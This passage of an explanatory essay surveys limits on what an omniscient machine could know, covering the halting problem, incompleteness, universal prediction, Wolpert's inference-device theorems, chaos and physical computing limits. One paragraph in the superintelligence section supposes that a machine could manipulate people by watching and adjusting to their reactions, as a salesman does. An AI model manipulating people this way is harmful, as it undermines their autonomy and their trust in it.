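4. She now gives D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.

H is wrong about D either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do, however much time or memory it has.

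The theorem still allows a program to decide a great many cases, and it covers only machines that follow a program. No one knows whether some physical process could do what no program can. But if engineers used such a process to build a machine that solved the halting problem for ordinary computers, the same proof would show that the machine could not solve the problem for machines of its own kind.

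A complete description of a system is not enough to know everything the system will do. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proves that a deterministic system capable of running any program can contain a complete description of itself. He adds that this is "no entitlement to omniscience", because the halting problem makes some of the system's behaviour impossible to predict.

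### What a set of axioms cannot prove

Mathematicians do not have to wait for a program to stop, because they can sometimes prove that it never will. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a program to check any proof. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931 and later strengthened, applies to every formal system that meets three conditions:

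- A program can recognise its axioms.
- It is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and the statement's negation.
- It includes a small amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.

Any such system leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor disproved. The halting problem gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version, for systems that prove only truths. One can translate "this program stops" into a statement about whole numbers. If the system could prove or disprove every such statement, a computer could list its proofs, shortest first, until it found a proof that the program stops or a proof that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

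The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in every system. Adding a truth that one system can't prove to its axioms creates a new system that proves it in one line, but other truths remain unprovable in the new system. If a machine keeps adding axioms by a fixed rule, the rule and the axioms together form one larger formal system, and the theorem applies to that too.

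The conditions matter because some systems that fail them are complete. Statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication have a complete set of axioms, and a program can determine whether any such statement is true. The same holds for Euclidean geometry and the basic arithmetic of the real numbers.

Goodstein's theorem, from 1944, is a more natural example than Gödel's own. To build the sequence that starts with 4, we write 4 as 2², replace every 2 with a 3 to get 3³, or 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 to get 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83. Goodstein proved that the sequence eventually falls to 0 whatever the starting number, though the one that starts with 4 takes more than 10 to the power of 121 million steps. His proof used principles stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard set of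 axioms for whole numbers, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem. It can prove that the sequence reaches 0 for any particular starting number, but not that this happens for all of them.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin's theorem, from the early 1970s, shows that unprovable truths like Gödel's are extremely common. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For every formal system that meets Gödel's conditions, there is some number such that the system cannot prove that *any* particular string has a complexity above it.

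Suppose a program of 5,000 bits can search through all the proofs of some system that proves only truths. It looks for a proof that some string has a complexity above 10,000, then prints that string. Writing the number 10,000 adds only 14 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of little more than 5,000 bits would print a string that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print. The search must therefore fail, so the system contains no such proof.

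Yet nearly all long strings are more complex than this limit. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for the usual systems and most natural ways of writing programs. If someone records 100,020 coin tosses as a string, the chance that its complexity is 100,000 or less is below one in 500,000. They can be almost certain that the string is above the limit, but no one can prove it in standard set theory. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can calculate such a limit from a system's axioms, but no program can produce, for every system, a string above that limit. Coin tosses do better than any program at this because they add information that the program does not have.

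*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) concludes that Chaitin's theorem makes incompleteness look inevitable. Chaitin went further and treated the limit as a measure of a system's own complexity, as if axioms could not prove anything containing more information than they did. His tutorial on the subject, *The Limits of Mathematics*, includes a working program for the search. But *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports an objection by the philosopher Panu Raatikainen that the limit depends heavily on the choice of programming language. A language with a built-in command for searching the proofs of set theory would greatly lower set theory's limit without changing which theorems set theory can prove. The theorem still holds, but the limit is a poor measure of how much a system can prove.

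### Whether people escape these limits

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. If he was right, people could know truths that no computer could prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his reasoning. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine has exactly Lucas's mathematical ability. The statements the machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system S. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when S has no proof of it. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce G. But Lucas can see that G is true, so he is not that machine. Adding G to the machine's axioms would make it a different machine, and Lucas would repeat the argument with a new G.

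The usual reply to Lucas is that Gödel proved only that if the system S is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. In standard cases S can prove this conditional too, so it gives Lucas no advantage over the machine. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that S is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so if Lucas is the machine, he cannot prove that S is consistent.

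Lucas replied that there are other ways to establish consistency. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a principle from outside it. But the outside principle has to be consistent too, and it is unclear how anyone could use a principle from outside their own mind. Lucas also pointed out that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people do not believe everything and drop a contradiction when they notice one. But a contradiction could be hidden too deeply for anyone to notice. In 1932 Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computing, suggested that Gödel's results would not apply to a system he had devised, but two of his students later proved that system inconsistent.

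The physicist Roger Penrose gave a new version of the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures his reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, so he knows that F is sound, and that it stays sound when he adds the assumption that F captures his reasoning. He can therefore see that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. But the enlarged system was supposed to capture everything he can work out, so the assumption that F captures his reasoning leads to a contradiction.

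David Chalmers considers the weakest step in Roger Penrose's argument to be the claim that we can know our own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. Drew McDermott finds this answer too vague. It also seems to assume that people can always tell which of their convictions are unassailable.

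In 1967, Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Gödel thought his results meant that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He believed the first but accepted that his theorems did not rule out the second, so they do not prove that people differ from machines.

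### Whether one learner could learn everything

The no-free-lunch theorem is the usual reason to doubt that a machine could learn from data the truths it cannot deduce. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third, and all eight sequences are equally likely. Whatever the first two digits are, the third is as likely to be 0 as 1, so "repeat the last digit" is right half the time, and so is "switch to the other digit". According to the theorem, all learning methods likewise perform equally well on average across all possible problems of a given kind, as long as every problem is equally likely.

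The theorem depends mainly on that last condition, because if all sequences are equally likely, the past contains no information about the future. Most of these imaginary worlds are also close to pure noise, since fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, note that some methods beat others once the problems have more structure. An omniscient machine would have to know only the actual world, which has plenty of structure, so the theorem is a weak objection to omniscience.

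Solomonoff induction, devised by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, assumes that some program generates the data. It gives every program a weight, which halves for each extra bit of length. At each step it discards the programs whose output contradicts the digits so far, then predicts the next digit output by the remaining programs with the larger total weight. Suppose a program of 100 bits generates the sequence. With a suitable way of writing programs, the weights add up to at most 1, and the correct program has a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰. Every wrong prediction removes at least half the remaining weight. The correct program is never discarded, so the remaining weight can't fall below 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the method can make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

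No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. A program may run for years without printing its next digit, and the method requires determining whether it ever will, which is the halting problem again. A more direct proof starts with any predictor that a computer can run. Someone can write a program that works out each prediction and prints the opposite digit, so the predictor will be wrong about every digit of this sequence. Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a program can print, so no computer can run it.

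*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this trick to limit how short a general predictor can be. It counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. Suppose a predictor is 1,000 bits long, and the instructions for printing the opposite of its predictions take another 50. The resulting sequence has a program of 1,050 bits, and the predictor gets every prediction wrong, so it cannot learn all sequences with programs that short. In general, a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

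Some AI researchers have hoped for a "master algorithm", one short program that could learn anything from data. Legg's theorem rules this out if "anything" means every sequence that a program can print. But a short program can still learn some very complex sequences, such as any that repeats the same million random digits over and over.

Legg also proves that one short predictor learns every sequence that does not take extremely long to compute. It learns a sequence if some program prints the first n digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for every large enough n. The sequences that no short predictor can learn take longer than that, so nobody could generate many digits of one. A short master algorithm is therefore possible in principle for almost any sequence that people could use. But Legg's version runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps before it predicts the next digit. After 50 digits,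 one prediction requires about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 160,000 years to make it.

A short, fast predictor fails on some sequence that is about as easy to generate as its own guesses, because printing the opposite of its predictions takes hardly more computing than making them. An opponent with a copy of the machine could use this method to beat it every time in a guessing game.

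Beyond some value of n, moreover, no formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Legg thinks this value is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language. The argument resembles Chaitin's. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor, but a predictor that general has no short description. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Proofs about less general predictors are still possible, and Legg proves that his own short predictor learns every sequence in its class.

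### Answers that cost too much

A real computer has finite memory, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. If it returns to the same state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. But a computer with a million on-off parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with about 301,000 digits, and it might pass through a large share of them before repeating one.

Chess is also decidable, because a big enough computer could work backwards from every finished position. There are roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a machine that examined a billion billion of them a second would need about three billion billion years. A shortcut might exist for the ordinary board, but Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that when chess is generalised to boards of any size, the time needed for perfect play must grow exponentially with board size. Nobody has proved anything comparable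 for factoring.

The arithmetic of addition alone has the same drawback. A program can decide every statement in it, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the time required can grow as fast as 2 to a power that itself grows exponentially with the length of the statement. A machine could therefore have a method for deciding every statement and still be unable to decide most of the longer ones in practice. Aaronson's account of knowledge would suggest that a method is worth little if it takes too long to use.

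### Getting closer without knowing how close

A machine that can't solve the halting problem can still make progress on it. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, listing each program that stops. Every program that ever stops will eventually appear on the list. Suppose that after a day the machine has started a million programs and 600,000 have stopped. At least 600,000 of that million stop, and as the machine continues, its count for that million can only rise towards the true total.

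No program can calculate, for every length, a number of steps by which all programs of that length that will ever stop have stopped. If one could, anyone could run a program for that many steps and conclude that it would run forever if it was still going. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The "busy beaver" records show how quickly the waiting time grows. They cover Turing machines, very simple computers that write symbols on a tape. The machines here use only two symbols and start with a blank tape. The table gives the most steps any of them takes before stopping.

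| Internal states | Most steps before stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

Researchers proved the last figure only in 2024. For six states, the record is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) considers the most 1s a machine with a given number of states can print before it stops. It uses Chaitin's theorem to show that, for any well-known mathematical theory, there is some number of states for which the theory cannot prove any upper limit on this record, although the record is a definite number.

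A computer can approximate a string's Kolmogorov complexity from above. As *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) explains, it can start with the length of the string as its estimate and lower the estimate whenever it finds a shorter program that prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the right value and stays there, but in general nobody can tell when that has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string.

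Either search could be turned into a machine that always has an answer. To answer whether a program stops, the machine runs it, says "no" in the meantime, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once for each program, and its final answer is always right. For all programs up to a given length, its answers will eventually all be correct at the same time. It would then have a complete set of true answers without knowing that the set was complete, much like Bass's Todd.

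Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to the claim that a certain program stops for *every* starting number. Even a program that revises its guesses cannot eventually settle on the right answer to all questions of this form, because seeing a program stop for finitely many starting numbers doesn't show that it will stop for the next one.

The share of halting problem cases that a single program can answer correctly depends on how programs are encoded as strings of bits. Under some natural encodings, every attempt gets at least a fixed share of long programs wrong or leaves them unanswered, so no program can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. That fixed share could be very small.

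### Whether anyone needs the missing answers

One could object that undecidable questions are curiosities. Hardly anyone wants to know the exact complexity of 100,020 coin tosses, and Gödel constructed his statement only to prove his theorem. The programs that people write are usually much easier to analyse than D. A tool called T2 can automatically prove that certain parts of Windows device drivers always finish. Programmers can also use a restricted language in which every program stops.

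But undecidability also affects questions that people had asked for their own sake. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of open problems, one of which called for a method of deciding whether an equation such as x² + y² = 3 has a solution in whole numbers. This one has none, but x² + y² = 2 has the solution x = 1, y = 1. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no method works for all equations of this kind. The first problem on Hilbert's list was the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. It can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, and some philosophers doubt that it is either true or false. If it is neither, there is no answer that an omniscient machine would have to know.

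Almost all of mathematics relies on the consistency of set theory. A program could search set theory for a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program will run forever, but set theory cannot prove that it will. A proof checker cannot settle whether the axioms are consistent, because it confirms only that a theorem follows from them. Still, few mathematicians doubt the axioms.

In computer security, an attacker can deliberately choose a hard case. Suppose a company wants a tool that can tell, for any program, whether it will ever send out a user's password. An attacker can take a harmless program whose halting is hard to decide and add an instruction to send the password when it stops. A tool that was always right would solve the halting problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. That is too strong for individual programs,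 since people can prove that some of them never send the password. The company could therefore refuse to run any program without such a proof, though it would then reject some safe programs.

A machine could be enormously useful without answering every question, but a single unanswered question about arithmetic is enough to refute the claim that it is omniscient about arithmetic. It is also hard to know in advance which questions can harmlessly go unanswered. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a machine that checks the even numbers in order will eventually find one that refutes it. If the conjecture is true, it may or may not be provable from the usual axioms, and a thousand years of failed searching for a proof would not show whether to keep searching or look for new axioms.

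## Limits on a knower that is part of the world it describes

A machine could leave some questions about arithmetic unanswered and still know every fact about the physical world. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could analyse all this data. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

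Laplace's conclusion needs four assumptions:

- The demon has exact data.
- It knows the laws of nature, and they leave nothing to chance.
- It can do an unlimited amount of calculation.
- It stands outside the world it predicts.

Physicists disagree about the second assumption, since on some interpretations of quantum mechanics individual events are random. But even in a deterministic world, the fourth assumption would be false of any real machine.

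### Asking a machine about its own answer

Suppose a machine answers questions by lighting either a "yes" lamp or a "no" lamp at 11 o'clock. At 10 o'clock someone asks it, "Will you light the 'no' lamp?" If it lights "yes", it has not lit "no", so its answer is wrong. If it lights "no", it has done what the question described, so the correct answer was "yes" and it is wrong again.

The program D in the halting proof defeats H by a similar trick, but this version does not depend on what programs can compute. The physicist David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned it into a general theorem about what he calls inference devices:

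1. Consider every history of the universe that the laws of physics allow and in which the device exists.
2. In each history the device has a setup, which includes its question, its data and its program. It also has a conclusion, which is either "yes" or "no".
3. Choose a physical variable, such as whether the sky is cloudy or clear at noon. The device *infers* this variable if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question of whether the variable has that value.
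4. Now let the variable be the device's own conclusion. For the value "no", the device would need a setup that makes it answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". No such setup exists.

Every device therefore fails to infer at least one variable. The definition counts even answers that are right by accident, so a stricter definition would not let the demon infer everything either.

The machine can still make correct predictions about itself. If someone asks, "Will you light the 'yes' lamp?", either answer is right. A second machine could also correctly answer the question that the first one can't, perhaps by examining the first machine's wiring.

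The same difficulty can affect questions about the world outside the machine. If the "yes" lamp also opens a tap, asking whether the bucket below will be empty at noon may be equivalent to asking the lamp question. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* gives a general way to construct such questions. It considers every state of the universe at 11 o'clock in which the machine is answering "yes", and uses the laws of physics to work out what each state becomes by noon. The question put to the machine at 10 o'clock is whether the universe at noon will be in none of those later states. In a deterministic world, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the machine answers "no".

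Neither more computing power nor putting the correct answer into the machine's program would help, because the machine's reply would make that answer false. The theorem holds regardless of the order of events, so it also rules out a general-purpose memory or measuring instrument that never fails. Wolpert concluded in an earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, that nobody can build a computer that is certain to predict every system before the system reaches the predicted state. That proof assumes that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first.

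### Two machines that predict each other

Laplace could try to get round the theorem by building a second demon to predict the first. The second demon might succeed, because for any single variable there is a possible device that can infer it. But the first demon could not then infer everything about the second.

Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ. The table shows every combination.

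| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. His second theorem states that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other. If Bob always predicts Alice correctly, for example, Alice will get some questions about Bob wrong. In any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

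A team of demons would do no better, even if an overseer chose the best demon for each question, because the overseer and the team together form one device that cannot infer its own conclusion.

### How little the theorems rule out

The first theorem shows only that each device has at least one variable it cannot infer. A further result raises that minimum to three yes-or-no variables if another, distinguishable device can infer the first one and the two devices' conclusions are not always the same or always opposite. The real number may be far larger, but the theorems do not show that it is. Wolpert acknowledges that the limits often don't matter, because people usually want a device to infer particular variables, not all of them. A computer that forecasts tomorrow's rain has no difficulty of this kind as long as its forecast doesn't affect the rain.

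The second theorem also becomes much weaker when devices only need to be right most of the time. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* describes two distinguishable devices that predict each other with almost perfect accuracy. The awkward combinations of questions can still occur, but they rarely do.

A stricter limit applies again if the two devices' setups are statistically independent. Suppose each device has two equally likely setups and an accuracy score, where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. The product of the two scores cannot exceed 1/4. For example, both devices can score 1/2 if each always answers one of its two questions correctly and guesses the other, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time.

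People also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, notes that a market forecast can move the market and a political forecast can change turnout. But a forecaster can often allow for this. Suppose an app announces that a share p of drivers will use a bridge, and the share who actually use it is 0.9 − 0.5p because some drivers avoid a predicted crowd. If the app announces 0.6, the actual share is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the forecast is correct. Wolpert also rejects the claim that a prediction can never account for its own effect, and cites control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, as a counterexample. The lamp question has no correct answer of this kind because it allows only two answers, and giving either one makes it false.

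### Foretelling a discovery

Popper had another argument against predicting the future. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used it against historicism, by which he meant the view that social science can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* lists its steps, which in outline are:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
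2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As an article on Mises Wire explains, anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. Someone in 1957 who fully understood how the internet would work, for instance, would already have made the discovery.

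This is a good argument about the full content of a discovery, but forecasters often need to know much less. In 1960, a mathematician could have correctly predicted that someone would prove within 20 years that four colours are enough for any map, without knowing how the proof would go. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. An economist can also forecast that better batteries will lead to more electric cars without being able to design the batteries. Popper's third step therefore doesn't follow for every feature of history.

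He has a stronger case when a discovery depends on a concept that nobody has yet. In 1800 no one could have estimated the chance that physicists would discover radioactivity within a century, because no one could have described radioactivity.

Popper's argument sets no limit on how fast knowledge can grow. If a machine works out today what people would otherwise have discovered tomorrow, it has made the discovery a day earlier. It could also make a century's worth of discoveries in a week. The argument also allows one party to predict what another will learn, as a chemistry teacher predicts what her pupils will find in next week's experiment. A machine far ahead of human science could predict human discoveries in the same way.

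If the machine is going to learn something between noon and one o'clock, it could not know at noon everything it will know at one. Popper's argument does not apply to an omniscient being, because such a being has nothing left to learn.

### Errors that double

Laplace's demon had exact data, but real instruments have limited precision. In some systems even a tiny error soon ruins a prediction. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, multiply it by 10 and drop the part before the decimal point:

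0.2718281… → 0.718281… → 0.18281… → 0.8281…

Each step moves the next digit into first place. Someone who measured the starting number to seven decimal places knows nothing about where it will be after seven steps, even though the rule is exact and involves no chance. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic.

In many chaotic systems the errors grow more slowly. If an error doubles in every time unit, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, then a starting error of ε allows a useful forecast for

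log₂(Δ/ε) time units.

| Starting error, as a fraction of Δ | Time units before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | About 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | About 20 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | About 30 |

If a forecast's error doubles in each unit of time, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten units, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors in weather forecasts doubled every day, a detailed forecast one year ahead would require a starting error of about one part in 10¹¹⁰.

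Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that no amount of intelligence can remove this barrier. They say weather simulations are useful for up to about ten days, after which the historical average for the place is more accurate. Forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily, and they guess that this is because available computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day of forecasting has become exponentially harder. Better instruments cannot extend the forecast forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. In a chaotic system, uncertainty on the scale of atoms can grow until it affects visible events.

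Distant objects add further errors, and even tiny errors can grow quickly. *The Structure of Opacity* considers perfect billiard balls for which an error in the angle of impact grows tenfold with each collision, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would ruin the prediction after about 100 collisions. The essay also reports the physicist Michael Berry's argument that the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the motion of molecules in a gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions, and that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table would make the balls unpredictable after six or seven. A machine predicting the balls' motion from beside the table would pull on them too, so it would have to include its own moving parts in the calculation.

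Some long-range forecasts are possible even in chaotic systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

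### How much room there is above human ability

Heninger and Johnson were responding to the idea that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. They define a superintelligence as a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics. They describe two kinds of task where it could do little better than people: tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, such as forecasting the weather on a date next year.

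They think some important human behaviour may also belong in the second group. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, which might make it hard for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long time. But they admit that nobody knows whether chaos in the brain can amplify uncertainty from atoms to behaviour.

Limits on exact prediction may not protect people much from manipulation. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict every wobble, but can watch the broom and correct its movements. A salesman likewise adjusts what he says to a customer's reactions without predicting what the customer will think an hour later, and a machine that could observe a person's reactions could do the same.

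Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks can be done far better than humans do them. One reader objected that the essay conflates two claims, that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and that it would not greatly surpass people. He imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion exceptionally able people, all cooperating and running at 100 times human speed. This AI could not forecast the weather on a given date next year, he said, but it could do far more science and engineering than humanity does now.

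The objection is sound, and how far a superintelligence would surpass people depends on why a task is hard. *The Structure of Opacity* suggests that its advantage would be greatest where people lack an idea, such as a new theory, a proof or a better experiment. It could also waste less time and material, but some experiments would still be slow. If the only record of an event has been destroyed, even the best reasoner can recover only what other traces reveal. Questions about what people should do may depend on conflicting preferences rather than missing facts.

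### A computer the size of the universe

A computer needs energy to change its state. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with energy E can perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is a very small constant from quantum mechanics. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Memory has a limit too, because a system can store only as many bits as it needs to number its distinguishable states.

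In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to the observable universe. He estimated from its density, size and age that all its matter could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits might rise to about 10¹²⁰, but physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure.

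Some simple tasks exceed even these numbers. A table with one bit for every possible setting of 300 switches would need 2³⁰⁰ bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Trying every string of 400 binary digits would take about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ attempts. A computer built from all the matter in the observable universe would therefore need a shortcut to answer some short questions.

Lloyd's figures are also the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the observable universe accurately. A machine made from only part of the universe has less energy and memory than the whole, so it could not simulate everything in full detail, let alone faster than events happen.

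The speed of light adds a separate limit. A signal would take nearly 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit, so its distant parts could not share results quickly. Information from beyond a boundary called the particle horizon has not had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang, so no instrument here could have recorded physical facts about what lies there.

The delay limits predictions even of nearby events. To predict exactly what will happen in a room one second from now, a machine in the room would need data from everything within 300,000 kilometres, because an influence from anywhere in that region could arrive in time. But light from the edge of the region also takes a second to reach the room, so the data would arrive at the same moment as the influence it was meant to predict. The machine could see slower objects, such as asteroids, before they arrived.

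### Why a part cannot hold the whole

Suppose a world consists of ten switches, four of which serve as a machine's memory. The other six have 64 possible settings, but the memory has only 16. Some memory settings must therefore stand for more than one setting of the outside world, and the machine cannot tell those apart.

A regular world is easier to record. If the six outside switches come in three pairs, and the switches in each pair always match, the six have only eight possible combined settings. The machine can record these exactly with three of its four switches. Compression can shorten a description without losing information only if it exploits a regularity, and most long strings of digits have none.

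A machine that recorded the whole world would also have to record itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) explains that a computer that accurately simulated the universe from inside would have to simulate itself, and that simulated computer would be running another simulation, and so on.

This regress does not make every complete self-description impossible. The following instruction reproduces itself when someone carries it out:

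*Write this phrase twice, putting the second copy in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, putting the second copy in quotation marks:"*

A program can print its own text in much the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this follows from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene proved that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program does the same thing as its own transformed version. A program can therefore obtain its own complete text and use it in a calculation.

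But a program's text stays the same while its memory changes. If every bit of the memory can vary independently, a smaller part of the memory cannot hold a copy of the whole, just as four switches cannot record the positions of six. A machine may therefore know exactly how it works without having a full record of what it is doing at each moment.

A compressed record can also leave out detail and still be useful. A subway map shows how to get from one station to another but not where the hills are. The temperature and pressure of a gas are two numbers that describe the combined effect of a huge number of molecules, but nobody can work out from them which molecule will hit a particular patch of glass. As *The Structure of Opacity* points out, each way of compressing the world preserves the answers to some questions and loses others. An omniscient machine would need to answer every question,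 so it could not leave out any detail.

Chess shows what a compressed record can lose. A complete table of the game would need an entry for every legal position, far more than anyone could store. Researchers at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network played fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but it was weaker than Stockfish. It captured much of what makes a position good, but not the exact value of every position.

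If the universe's laws and starting state are simple, and nothing happens by chance, a short program could generate its whole history, and a small machine could store that program. To predict tomorrow's events, though, the machine might have to run the program through billions of years of history, which in full detail would take at least the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated.

Some questions have shortcuts. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without tracking the Moon's atoms, because the Moon's overall motion hardly depends on what each atom does. It is often hard to know whether another question has a shortcut until someone has looked for one.
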